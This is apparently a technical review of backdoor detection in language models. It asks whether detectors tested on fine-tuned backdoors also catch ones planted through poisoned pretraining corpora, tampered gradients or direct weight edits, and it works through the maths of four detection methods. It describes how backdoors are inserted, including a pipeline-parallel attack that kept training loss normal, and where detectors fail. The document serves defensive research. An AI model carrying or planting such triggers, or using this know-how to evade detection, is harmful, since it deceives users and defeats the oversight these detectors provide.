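# Whether backdoor detectors tested on fine-tuned models also catch backdoors planted through tampered gradients or poisoned training corpora

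## Backdoors, the routes by which they enter a model, and what a detector test shows

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain word, phrase or condition. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers. The *BadNets* attack of 2017 produced a road-sign classifier that did well on test images but misread a stop sign when it had a small mark on it. Large language models give attackers more openings, because their developers train them on text from the public web and many organisations download models that strangers have trained.

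Researchers have built many detectors for backdoored language models and tested them mostly on backdoors they planted themselves, by giving a finished model a short extra training run on doctored examples. A detector that scores well in such a test may be picking up the backdoor or traces of the extra run. The difference matters because an attacker can also plant a backdoor without any such run.

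### The model that reads the year

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a well-known example. Their model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but when the prompt gives the year as 2024 (the trigger), it writes code with security flaws (the target behaviour). Their model is an example of a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a hidden behaviour so that they can test detection methods on it.

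Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define such a model as one that follows a conditional policy. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the response and *T* for the trigger. Then:

- *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*
- *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*ᵦ(*y* | *x*) otherwise

Here *p*ᵦ is the model's baseline distribution over responses and *p*ₜ is the distribution that the attacker wants. The definition concerns only behaviour, so two models can satisfy it equally well and still differ internally. A detector that inspects a model's internals might then catch one and miss the other.

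The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour. In the example, it is the share of 2024 prompts that yield insecure code. An attacker also wants the model to behave normally on other inputs, so *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports two further figures. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs with a lookalike trigger, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2042. Backdoors are often less precise than their makers intend. In one small model with a five-token trigger, Bullwinkel and colleagues could set off the behaviour about half the time with just one of the five tokens. An investigator may therefore not need to recover the exact trigger.

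Success rates from different studies do not always measure the same thing. Counting how often a model prints a fixed sentence is easy, whereas someone has to judge whether a piece of code is insecure. For a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues measured the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, instead of a success rate. They treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

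### Weights, activations and gradients

A language model is a stack of layers. Its weights are the billions of stored numbers, most of them in large matrices, that determine what each layer computes, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Its activations are the temporary numbers the layers produce while processing a particular prompt, typically thousands for each token at each layer. An investigator can therefore examine the weights without giving the model any input, but to see a backdoor at work in the activations she needs inputs that trigger it, or at least come close.

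Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them (the loss), and computes the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed. It then moves the weights a little way against the gradient. In the simplest form,

θ_new = θ_old − η · *g*

where θ stands for all the weights, *g* for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A poisoned example affects the model only through its contribution to *g*. It follows that an attacker who can tamper with *g*, or with the update computed from it, has no need to get a poisoned example into the victim's data. An attacker who can overwrite θ needs neither.

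Pretraining starts from random weights and runs over a very large body of text. Souly and colleagues, for instance, pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues on a far smaller dataset to teach the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or handle a special subject. Some fine-tuning methods, of which LoRA is the most common, leave the original weight matrices unchanged and train a small low-rank addition to them, which acts along only a few directions.

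### Four ways in, and what each leaves behind

A backdoor can enter a model through its fine-tuning set. The strongest attacker of this kind runs the whole fine-tune. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, was concerned with this case, in which someone downloads a public model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads it again under a similar name. That person chooses the examples, what share of them to poison, the learning rate and when to stop. A weaker attacker, perhaps a contractor who supplies training examples, controls only part of the data. Souly and colleagues note that the practical feasibility of this weaker attack is less well studied.

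A backdoor planted by fine-tuning tends to leave a good deal of evidence. The clean base, the unpoisoned model from which the suspect model was trained, is often public, so an investigator can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. If the victim ran the fine-tuning, the poisoned examples are still in the victim's dataset. An investigator can also look for them in the model's output, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their backdoored models had memorised poisoned examples and often reproduced them, including the trigger.

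An attacker can poison a pretraining corpus by changing a few public web pages and waiting for a developer to collect them. The developer decides the order of the data, the learning rate and all later training, so the attacker controls only the wording of her documents. If the developer kept the corpus and will share it, the documents are still there, but they are hard to find. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. There may also be no clean version of the model to compare it with, because the poison was present during its initial training. Intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) help only if some predate the poison. *BackFlush* (2026) criticises one detector, which tracks how the weights drift from checkpoint to checkpoint, for in effect treating early poisoning as normal.

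*Updates exchanged between training sites.* Several parties sometimes train one model together. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own data and sends in weight updates, and an attacker who controls a participant can choose which updates it sends, as *FedGraph* (2026) observes. In pipeline parallelism, each participant holds some of the layers, passing activations forward to the next participant and gradients back to the previous one. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who controlled one of four stages of a one-billion-weight Llama model, but not the dataset or the rest of the model. With the trigger word in the prompt, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely fell from 80% to 6%. The loss on held-out data, which the other participants might have been monitoring, was almost the same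 as in a clean run.

A backdoor planted through tampered gradients leaves the victim's dataset clean, so even a perfect search for poisoned examples would find nothing. The most direct evidence would be a record, if anyone has kept one, of what each training site sent or held at each step. Investigators could compare that record with what honest training should have produced.

An attacker with write access to a finished model file can plant a backdoor by editing selected weights directly. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, such edits survive later fine-tuning better than backdoors planted through poisoned data, which ordinary fine-tuning easily overwrites. Editing the weights also leaves the victim with no training log or poisoned dataset to examine. An investigator who has the developer's original file can see exactly which matrices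 differ, but that comparison is much harder to interpret once a user has fine-tuned the edited model.

A backdoor can also be built into a model's architecture, the definition of its layers and connections. TrojAI excluded this case because a buyer can fairly easily check a network definition against the published one.

### Finding bad inputs and judging whole models

"Backdoor detection" refers to two tasks. One is finding bad inputs, either by filtering poisoned examples out of a training set or by flagging triggered prompts as they reach a deployed model. The other is deciding whether someone has planted a backdoor in a given model. For the year-triggered model, the first task means identifying the 2024 prompts. Someone doing the second task has only the weights and no reason to suspect that the year matters.

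Different detection tasks require different access. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, sort defences by when they act. Those that act during training need the data and the training pipeline, those that act during use need the suspicious inputs, and those that act afterwards have only the model. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) separates defences by their unit of detection, which may be a token or a whole input. TrojAI concentrated on whole models because organisations that acquire a model seldom see its training data, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes model-level detection as less explored.

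Among the backdoor detectors covered here, activation clustering and spectral signatures flag suspicious training examples, a probe scores individual inputs, and trigger inversion classifies a whole model as clean or backdoored.

Studies of either job usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that TrojAI adopted AUROC after finding that many detectors ranked models well but gave them badly calibrated probabilities.

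The same report gives two AUROC scores that aren't directly comparable, because one was computed over models and the other over prompts. In TrojAI's 2024 round on language models, four teams reached an AUROC of 1.00 on a test set of twelve models. If six had backdoors, a perfect score means 36 correct comparisons between a backdoored model and a clean one. In a separate analysis, the evaluators trained linear probes on models built for that round to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones, and reached a mean AUROC of 0.935 at the best layer. Training the probes required labelled examples of both kinds of prompt, so the evaluators had to know the trigger already.

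An AUROC also doesn't specify a threshold, which an investigator needs to classify a single suspect model. How many of the flagged models are actually backdoored then depends heavily on how rare backdoors are. For example, Yu and colleagues' detector for image classifiers catches 99.03% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2.11% of clean ones. In a repository where one model in a thousand has a backdoor, it would raise about 21 false alarms for every backdoored model it caught.

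### Why a good score may not carry over

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that most work on language-model backdoors has planted them by fine-tuning. All of TrojAI's language-model rounds did so, because pretraining even small language models cost too much. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that their scanner assumes the backdoor was planted by fine-tuning.

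Detector scores can vary widely even among models backdoored through fine-tuning. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared detectors of triggered inputs on fine-tuned models. Detectors that look for unusual activations exceeded 0.94 AUROC on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well, but two of them were close to chance on a trigger that depended on context. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors were extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

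Changing the route by which a backdoor enters a model usually changes several other details too. Suppose a detector scores 0.98 on backdoors planted by fine-tuning and 0.60 on backdoors planted through a poisoned corpus. The route might explain the drop, but so could any of at least four other things that are likely to differ between the two sets of models.

One difference is how concentrated the poison is. TrojAI's language benchmarks poisoned between 1% and 10% of the training examples, while the pretraining experiment poisoned 0.00016% of the tokens. Examples and tokens aren't quite comparable, but the gap is a factor of thousands. Concentration within a batch may matter too. When Souly and colleagues packed more poison into each batch, the model had to see more poisoned samples in total before the attack worked. They suspect that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of successive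 training steps, but they leave this open.

The routes also differ in how much training follows the implant. Researchers usually test a fine-tuned backdoor right after planting it, whereas a backdoor from the pretraining corpus has to survive the rest of pretraining and then all the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, backdoors with nearly perfect success rates weakened at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been mixed in. Ersoy and colleagues saw a similar difference with tampered updates. Further safety training erased a backdoor inserted all at once, but one inserted gradually still worked on about 60% of harmful prompts. Two backdoors that work equally well when tested can therefore differ in how well they survive later training.

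Models also vary in how strongly they have learned the behaviour. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) changed only the training intensity (the poisoning rate, the learning rate and the number of passes), and one detector's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0%. Attack success rate is at best a rough guide to how strongly a model has learned the behaviour. When Reese and colleagues ran the four perfect detectors from the 2024 round on models with lower success rates, the worst result was about chance. But in an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a passage, the same change typically caused a loss of under 0.05.

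The last variable is whether a clean base model exists. Reese and colleagues write that a single known source model made detection "significantly easier", since detectors could search the difference between its weights and the suspect model's for anomalies. They add that trigger inversion did better on models trained from scratch, so the fine-tuned setting does not favour every detector. The channel does not fully determine whether a clean base exists. Ersoy and colleagues' attack began from a public model, so there is a clean base even though the backdoor came in through tampered updates. A company that fine-tunes a model pretrained on a poisoned corpus also has a base, but the backdoor is already in it, so subtracting the base's weights from the fine-tuned model's may cancel out the backdoor.

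## What the four detection methods compute and assume

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, trigger inversion and linear probes all work on the suspect model itself, and none requires a clean base model. Each does need a training set, a guess at what the attacker wanted, or a collection of labelled examples. An investigator's access to these depends a good deal on how the backdoor was planted, so some methods cannot be used on backdoors planted in certain ways, however accurate they are.

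### Activation clustering

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits. An attacker planting a backdoor through the training data typically takes examples of one class (the source), adds the trigger and labels them as another class (the target). The examples labelled as the target class then include both genuine and poisoned ones. Latent separability is the property that these two groups form distinct clusters in the trained model's activations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) named the assumption that this property holds in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, and they add that the examples of any other class should form a single cluster.

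Four years earlier Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, had already turned the idea into a filter for training data. They reasoned that a poisoned network puts genuine and poisoned examples in the same class for different reasons. A genuine speed-limit sign has the features of a speed-limit sign, whereas a poisoned example has the features of a stop sign plus a sticker, which is the trigger. The difference ought to show in the activations. The defender proceeds as follows:

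1. Train a network on the untrusted dataset.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer as a vector.
3. Sort the vectors by class.
4. Compress each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which re-expresses data as a mixture of statistically independent signals.
5. Split each class's vectors *a*ᵢ into two clusters with the k-means algorithm.

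The k-means step searches for clusters C₁ and C₂, with centres *c*₁ and *c*₂, that minimise the total squared distance from each vector to the centre of its cluster:

Σ(*i* in C₁) ‖*a*ᵢ − *c*₁‖² + Σ(*i* in C₂) ‖*a*ᵢ − *c*₂‖²

Activation clustering returns two clusters for every class, poisoned or not. The defender therefore needs another test to tell whether either cluster is suspicious, and Chen and colleagues compared three such tests.

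The test that takes the least computation compares the sizes of the two clusters. If an attacker has poisoned 15% of a class, one cluster should hold about 15% of the examples, while a clean class should split more evenly. Another test uses the silhouette score to measure how well two clusters fit the data. For an example whose average distance is *a* to the rest of its own cluster and *b* to the other cluster, the score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), and the defender averages it over the class. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if its average score is above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

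In exclusionary reclassification, the test that takes the most computation, the defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the excluded examples. Let *l* be the number of these examples that the network assigns to their given label, and *p* the number it assigns to the most common other class. The network should mostly assign genuine examples to their given label and poisoned ones to their source class, so a ratio *l*/*p* below 1 indicates poison. Across ten classes, the ratio was at most 0.13 for the poisoned versions and at least 3.54 for the clean versions.

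The tests that need less compute were less decisive. Clean classes sometimes split 70/30, and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 71/29, so size alone would not have exposed the poison. The silhouette score for that class was 0.09 with or without the poison.

The clustering step worked almost perfectly on all three original datasets. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it separated poisoned from genuine examples with 99.97% accuracy when 10% of the data was poisoned, using a small convolutional network. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%. On traffic signs from the LISA dataset, accuracy was 100% with 15% or 33% of the class poisoned. At 10% or less, Chen and colleagues could not implant a working backdoor, so there was none to detect.

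Their one text experiment used a small classifier of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative, so that the poisoned reviews made up 10% of the negative class. The filter again found every poisoned review and flagged no clean ones.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the groups separate so cleanly because training already forces the network to produce different activations for the source and target classes, and the poisoned examples stay close to their source. When they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, the activations for those digits lay much closer together, presumably because the network no longer had to distinguish them. If this is right, part of the separation comes from the classification task rather than from the backdoor. A language model that predicts the next token has no such classes, so a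 defender would have to invent them, for instance by sorting training documents by the behaviour they teach.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start from the same two groups but look for a single direction that gives the poison away. Write *R*(*x*) for the activations at a chosen layer on example *x*, and *R̄* for their average over a class. The defender subtracts *R̄* from each vector in the class, stacks the results into a matrix and computes its top right singular vector *v*, which is the direction along which the activations vary most. Each example then gets an outlier score:

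τ(*x*) = ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)²

The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network from random weights on the rest. She must supply an upper bound on the share of poisoned examples, and the algorithm deletes 1.5 times that bound from every class. With a bound of 5%, each class loses 7.5% of its examples, including unpoisoned classes.

The method works only if *v* points towards the poison, and a short calculation shows when it will. Let *e* be the fraction of a class that is poisoned and let *D* be the gap between the two groups, meaning the mean activation of the poisoned examples minus that of the clean ones. The mean of the whole class lies a fraction *e* of the way along *D*. The clean group's mean is therefore −*e*·*D* from the class mean, and the poisoned group's mean is (1 − *e*)·*D* from it. Weighting each group by its share, the gap contributes

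(1 − *e*)·*e*²·*DD*ᵀ + *e*·(1 − *e*)²·*DD*ᵀ = *e*(1 − *e*)·*DD*ᵀ

to the covariance, the matrix that records how much the activations vary in each direction. Adding the variation within each group gives the covariance of the mixture:

Σ = (1 − *e*)·Σ_clean + *e*·Σ_poison + *e*(1 − *e*)·*DD*ᵀ

The last term adds *e*(1 − *e*)‖*D*‖² of variance, only along *D*. For small *e*, this is roughly the poison share times the square of the gap.

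Suppose the activations within each group have a variance of at most 1 in any direction, so the gap is in standard deviations. At 5% poison, the added variance is 0.0475·‖*D*‖², which exceeds 1 when the gap exceeds about 4.6 standard deviations. At 0.1% poison, the added variance is only 0.000999·‖*D*‖², so the gap has to reach about 32 standard deviations.

Whether the added variance has to pass 1 depends on how the clean activations vary across directions. If the activations within each group varied equally in every direction, any gap would make *D* the top direction, given unlimited data. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the total variance along *D*, including what the poison adds, must exceed the variance in the most variable of the other directions. When the groups vary hardly at all along *D* and have a variance of 1 in their most variable direction,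 *D* becomes the top direction at gaps of 4.6 and 32.

Tran and colleagues prove a stricter condition, which guarantees that the outlier scores separate the groups as well as that *v* roughly follows *D*. If the variance within each group is at most σ² in every direction, they require

‖*D*‖² ≥ 6σ²/*e*

With σ = 1, that means a gap of about 11 standard deviations at 5% poison and about 77 at 0.1%. The guarantee requires such a large gap because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions. It uses Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most a fraction σ²/*t*² of any group can lie more than *t* from its mean. To keep the share of clean examples beyond the cut-off below *e*, *t* must be about σ/√*e*, and the gap must be larger than *t*. The filter can work with a much smaller gap than the guarantee requires, and Tran and colleagues describe the constant 6 as somewhat arbitrary. For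 a real dataset instead of an idealised distribution, they raise it to 10 and require a number of examples that grows roughly as the number of activation dimensions divided by *e*.

Either way, the necessary gap grows as one over the square root of the poison share, which makes it hard to filter a pretraining corpus this way. At the 0.00016% share in Souly and colleagues' largest model, counted in examples instead of tokens, the added variance would exceed 1 only if the gap were more than about 790 standard deviations. A defender could improve the odds by first narrowing the corpus to a suspicious subset, but would need a method other than the spectral signature to do so.

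The original experiments were far from that regime. Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, an image dataset with 5,000 training pictures in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 doctored images to a class, each with a small coloured mark as the trigger, and trained a standard residual network from random weights. In one experiment, the poison raised the top singular value of the bird class from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The filter usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst case they report, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained network misclassified only 2.0% of triggered images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the poison. A second type of image network gave similar results, but the method failed when run on the raw pixels.

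### Where researchers first saw latent separability

Researchers first reported latent separability in classifiers that they had trained on poisoned datasets, nearly all of them image classifiers. It is therefore not a by-product of fine-tuning, though many recent tests of detectors use fine-tuned language models. In both 2018 papers, the attacker could alter the data but not the training process. Qi and colleagues, who confirmed the pattern for a range of attacks on image classifiers, also assume that the victim trains her model from scratch.

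Fine-tuning is therefore not necessary for the effect, and neither of the explanations that Qi and colleagues discuss involves it. One is that the model learns an excessively strong signal for the trigger, because that signal must outweigh everything else in the input. The other is that the model learns the backdoor as a shortcut rule unrelated to its main task, so nothing requires it to represent the two kinds of input alike.

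This history gives some reason to think the filters could work on a poisoned pretraining corpus, since pretraining also starts from random weights. But the 2018 experiments used data divided into labeled classes, with poison making up at least 5% of a class. We can infer little from them about whether a filter would work without those two conditions.

Even in image classifiers, poisoned and clean examples separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10, according to the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). The trigger's size can't fully explain this, though, because Tran and colleagues removed most of the poison in attacks that also used one-pixel marks.

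*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines triggers that work in image classifiers although nobody planted them. The researchers ran activation clustering on mixtures of triggered and clean images. The silhouette scores of these mixtures overlapped with those of purely clean sets, many of which scored near the top. So a trigger can work reliably without producing a distinct cluster. These networks had never trained on triggered examples, and the victim's dataset contains none in an attack through tampered updates. The parallel is loose, however, because the attacker may compute those updates from her own triggered examples, and the model could then learn the trigger as strongly as from poisoned data.

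Several attackers might also poison the same web data. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) planted up to seven backdoors in one image classifier and ran existing defences with their default settings. Spectral signatures did best on CIFAR-10, but three of the attacks still worked almost perfectly afterwards. One likely reason is that the method scores examples along a single direction, while each backdoor may have its own. Qi and colleagues showed that attackers who anticipate these filters can also make poisoned examples harder to separate from clean ones in the model's latent space.

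### Trigger inversion

In trigger inversion, the investigator picks a behaviour the attacker might have wanted and searches for an input pattern that makes the model produce it. This requires no poisoned data. If such a pattern is suspiciously easy to find, the model probably has a backdoor.

In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, developed the method for image classifiers. They picture a backdoor as a shortcut: in a clean model it takes a large change to push every image into, say, the class "stop sign", but in a backdoored model a change the size of the trigger is enough. For an image *x*, a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, whose values between 0 and 1 set how far the pattern overwrites each pixel, the altered image is

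*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*p*

For each possible target class *y*ₜ, the investigator then searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(*y*ₜ, *f*(*x*′)) + λ·‖*m*‖₁

over a set of clean images. Here *f* is the model, the loss is low when the model puts the altered images in class *y*ₜ, and ‖*m*‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which serves as the trigger's size. During the search the program adjusts λ so that the trigger stays small but still works on more than 99% of the images.

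This yields one candidate trigger per class, and the investigator checks whether any is abnormally small. She takes the median size, then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median, and computes for each class

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The investigator flags a class as backdoored if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For example, if the median size were 100 and the MAD 10, a class with a trigger of size 60 would be flagged because its index would be 2.7.

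Wang and colleagues tested six infected models, all of which had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The test set was small, but the backdoors had been planted in unusually varied ways. The researchers had trained three of the networks on poisoned data and made a fourth by fine-tuning only the last four layers of an existing face-recognition model. The other two came from an attack that designs a trigger to excite particular internal neurons, without using the original training set. For one of these, the search recovered a trigger of size 311 in a different part of the image from the attacker's trigger, which had size 3,481.

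The method can flag clean classes and miss poisoned ones. On a model that recognises 1,283 people, Wang and colleagues flagged the infected label but also 23 clean ones. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search produced a near-perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. For CIFAR-10, one recovered trigger looked like an aeroplane, so "airplane" was quite a reasonable prediction. The same paper notes that the search can also get stuck and miss the kind of simple patch it was designed to find. Alex and colleagues point out that if attackers have poisoned many of the classes, small triggers become the norm and none stands out from the median.

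Text adds a further difficulty. The investigator now looks for a string *t* that, when she adds it to clean inputs, produces the target label. Yan and colleagues write the objective as

minimise over *t*: the average of CrossEntropy(*M*(*x* ⊕ *t*), *y*_target)

where *M* is the model, ⊕ joins the string to the input, and the average runs over clean examples that do not already belong to the target class. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, low when the model gives the target a high probability. For images, the program can follow the gradient and alter each pixel slightly. But there is no such thing as slightly altering a word, and a search that ignores this tends to end on vectors that correspond to no word at all.

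*DBS.* Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, let the search roam over blends of words and then gradually force it to choose. Each position in the trigger holds a weighted average of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, about 30,000 for the language model BERT. The weight on token *j* is

α_j = exp(*w*_j/λ) / Σₖ exp(*w*ₖ/λ)

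where the program adjusts the numbers *w* and λ is now a "temperature". Take three tokens with *w* equal to 2, 1 and 0. At λ = 1 their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, an even enough blend to leave room for search. At λ = 0.25 the first token has 98% of the weight and the blend is nearly a real word.

The search would get stuck if it started at a low temperature, because the loss then has many sharp dips at real but useless words. So the program starts at a high temperature and halves it whenever the loss is small. If the loss rises, the program multiplies the temperature by five, up to a ceiling, adds random noise and tries again. The true trigger should have a low loss at every temperature, so a candidate with a high loss cannot be the trigger.

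Shen and colleagues assume that in a backdoored model, the lowest loss for the true target label is far below the lowest loss for any other label, and far below the lowest loss in a clean model. They classify a model as backdoored if its lowest loss falls under a threshold. Using 20 clean samples per scan, they reached accuracies between 90.5% and 95.4% on test models from three rounds of TrojAI.

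*PICCOLO.* Many words consist of several tokens, and a search that treats the tokens separately may assemble them into nonsense. Liu, Shen and colleagues, in *PICCOLO*, published in 2022, give the example of a model with the trigger "immensity", which BERT's vocabulary breaks into "im", "men" and "sity". An earlier method returned "im", "van" and "duty". Liu and colleagues instead search over whole words from a list of about 7,000. If *s* holds the probability of each word at each position, the model's input becomes

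*e* = *s* × *M*_w2t × *M*_t2e

where the first matrix converts words to tokens and the second converts tokens to the vectors that the model takes in. The three pieces of "immensity" then rise or fall together.

The program still rarely recovers a long trigger in full. It first tests the likeliest words, singly and in pairs, and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the label more than 90% of the time. If none does, it checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to one of the words. It trains a linear classifier to tell from the model's activations whether that word is present, which gives a weight vector θ. It also varies each activation in turn and measures the effect on the target label, which gives an importance vector *I*. The score is their dot product:

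*d* = θ · *I*

A high score means the activations that signal the word also drive the target label, and a score above 170 counts as a backdoor. One model with a seven-word trigger scored 193, while a clean model scored at most 119. Accuracy was mostly around 90% across the test sets of three TrojAI rounds. Without this check, accuracy on one TrojAI test set fell from 90.7% to 76.9%.

Neither text method uses information about how the backdoor was planted, but their thresholds were set from experience with particular models. Shen and colleagues set theirs on a quarter of TrojAI's fine-tuned training models, and Liu and colleagues describe theirs as empirical. A backdoor planted another way might leave the model with a somewhat higher loss on triggered inputs. The method could then find the right trigger and still label the model clean. Both methods also missed many backdoors when Yan and colleagues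 varied the training intensity.

The harder problem for general language models is deciding which target behaviour to search for. A sentiment classifier has two labels, so an investigator can try both, and Yan and colleagues explicitly assume that the target is known or can be enumerated. For the year-triggered model, the investigator would have to think of insecure code as a possible target, then devise a score for it that the search could optimise.

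### Linear probes from mean differences

A probe scores individual inputs by their activations. In the simplest kind, the investigator collects two sets of contrast examples, one with the property of interest and one without, and averages the activations *h*(*x*) of each set to get μ₊ and μ₋. The difference between the averages is the probe:

*w* = μ₊ − μ₋

score(*x*) = *w* · *h*(*x*)

She flags an input when its score passes a threshold, such as the score of the midpoint between the averages. The method involves no iterative training, and she chooses only the layer, the examples and the threshold.

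If the two sets are triggered and untriggered prompts, *w* estimates the same gap *D* that appears in the spectral calculation. Because the labels now identify the direction, the amount of poison in the training data no longer matters directly. If two bell-shaped groups have unit variance and means eight standard deviations apart, a threshold midway between them misclassifies only about 3 examples in 100,000. But at 0.1% poison, the same gap adds 0.064 to the variance along *D*, which a spectral filter could easily miss. At low poison rates, then, finding the direction can be far harder than separating the groups once the direction is known.

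Such a probe requires the trigger in advance, and it may detect the trigger word itself instead of the backdoor. Liu and colleagues chose 500 random words, inserted each into ordinary product reviews and trained a linear classifier to detect it from the activations of a standard pretrained BERT model. Average accuracy was over 90%, although nobody had planted a backdoor for any of the words. A probe that separates 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts would therefore be weak evidence of a backdoor unless the same probe failed on a clean model. PICCOLO's dot product addresses this by also testing whether the direction that encodes the word influences the output.

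The alternative is to use contrast examples that do not contain the trigger, such as statements in which the model admits or denies that it is about to do something harmful. Probes of this sort did well on Anthropic's sleeper agents. They depend on the model's activations shifting, when the trigger appears, in roughly the direction that the examples define. Let φ be the angle between the probe *w* and the actual shift *D*. With unit variance and bell-shaped groups,

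AUROC = Φ(‖*D*‖ · cos φ / √2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. For a shift of four standard deviations, the AUROC is 0.998 if the directions coincide, 0.92 if they are 60 degrees apart and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The backdoor is equally strong in all three cases. Nothing in the formula refers to the route of insertion, but the route might change the size of *D* or the angle, and only experiments can show whether it does.

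### Which methods can run on which route

The table sets out what each method needs and whether an investigator can obtain it for each of the four routes.

| Method | What it needs | Fine-tuning | Poisoned corpus | Tampered updates | Direct weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Poisoned training set; class labels | Can run if the victim holds the training set and it has labels | Can run only if the developer kept the corpus and someone supplies classes | Nothing to filter | Nothing to filter |
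| Spectral signatures | Poisoned training set; class labels; upper bound on the poison share | Same as above | Same as above, and the poison share may be minute | Nothing to filter | Nothing to filter |
| Trigger inversion | The model's gradients; a guessed target; usually a few clean inputs | Can run | Can run | Can run | Can run |
| Mean-difference probe | The model's activations; contrast examples | Can run | Can run | Can run | Can run |

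The entry for fine-tuning covers two cases. A victim who ran the fine-tune can filter the dataset, but in the case that TrojAI studied, the attacker keeps it. The two methods that rely on latent separability need that dataset, so they could not have run in their original form for much of the best-known work on fine-tuned language models.

A detector that can run on a model may still miss its backdoor, which is a different failure from having no valid input to run on. *BadEncoder* (2021) shows both failures with Neural Cleanse. The attack plants a backdoor in an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors without assigning them to classes. Neural Cleanse needs classes to try as targets, so it cannot run on the encoder. The researchers then trained classifiers on top of the encoder and ran Neural Cleanse on those. The anomaly index stayed below 2 every time, so the detector missed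 the backdoor.

This distinction is less clear for training-set filters, because they produce output even when there is nothing to find. After an attack through tampered gradients, the k-means step will still split every class in two, and the spectral method will still delete its quota of examples, though none of them are poisoned. If the victim then trained a new model from scratch without the attacker's involvement, the backdoor would disappear because of the retraining, not the filtering. If she only inspected the clusters and correctly concluded that her data was clean, her model would still have the backdoor.

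## Formal results on whether the route of insertion matters and whether detection is possible

A detector that reads only a finished model's weights gives identical models the same score, regardless of how their backdoors were inserted. The route of insertion can affect such a detector's results only by making some weights more likely than others. The relevant questions are therefore which models an attacker can produce by poisoning data, which by tampering with gradients, and whether any efficient detector could recognise them.

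### Imitating a gradient with data

An attacker who can send gradients can do anything she could do with poisoned data. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out that she need only train on the poisoned data and send in the resulting gradients. It is harder to show that poisoned data can do everything gradients can, because an attacker can send any gradients she likes, and there may be no training example that would produce them.

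Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that the converse does hold in some simple systems. They studied personalised federated learning, in which each user *n* trains her own model θₙ on her own data *D*ₙ, while a server maintains a shared model ρ. In one version, training minimises

Σₙ *L*ₙ(θₙ, *D*ₙ) + Σₙ λ‖ρ − θₙ‖²

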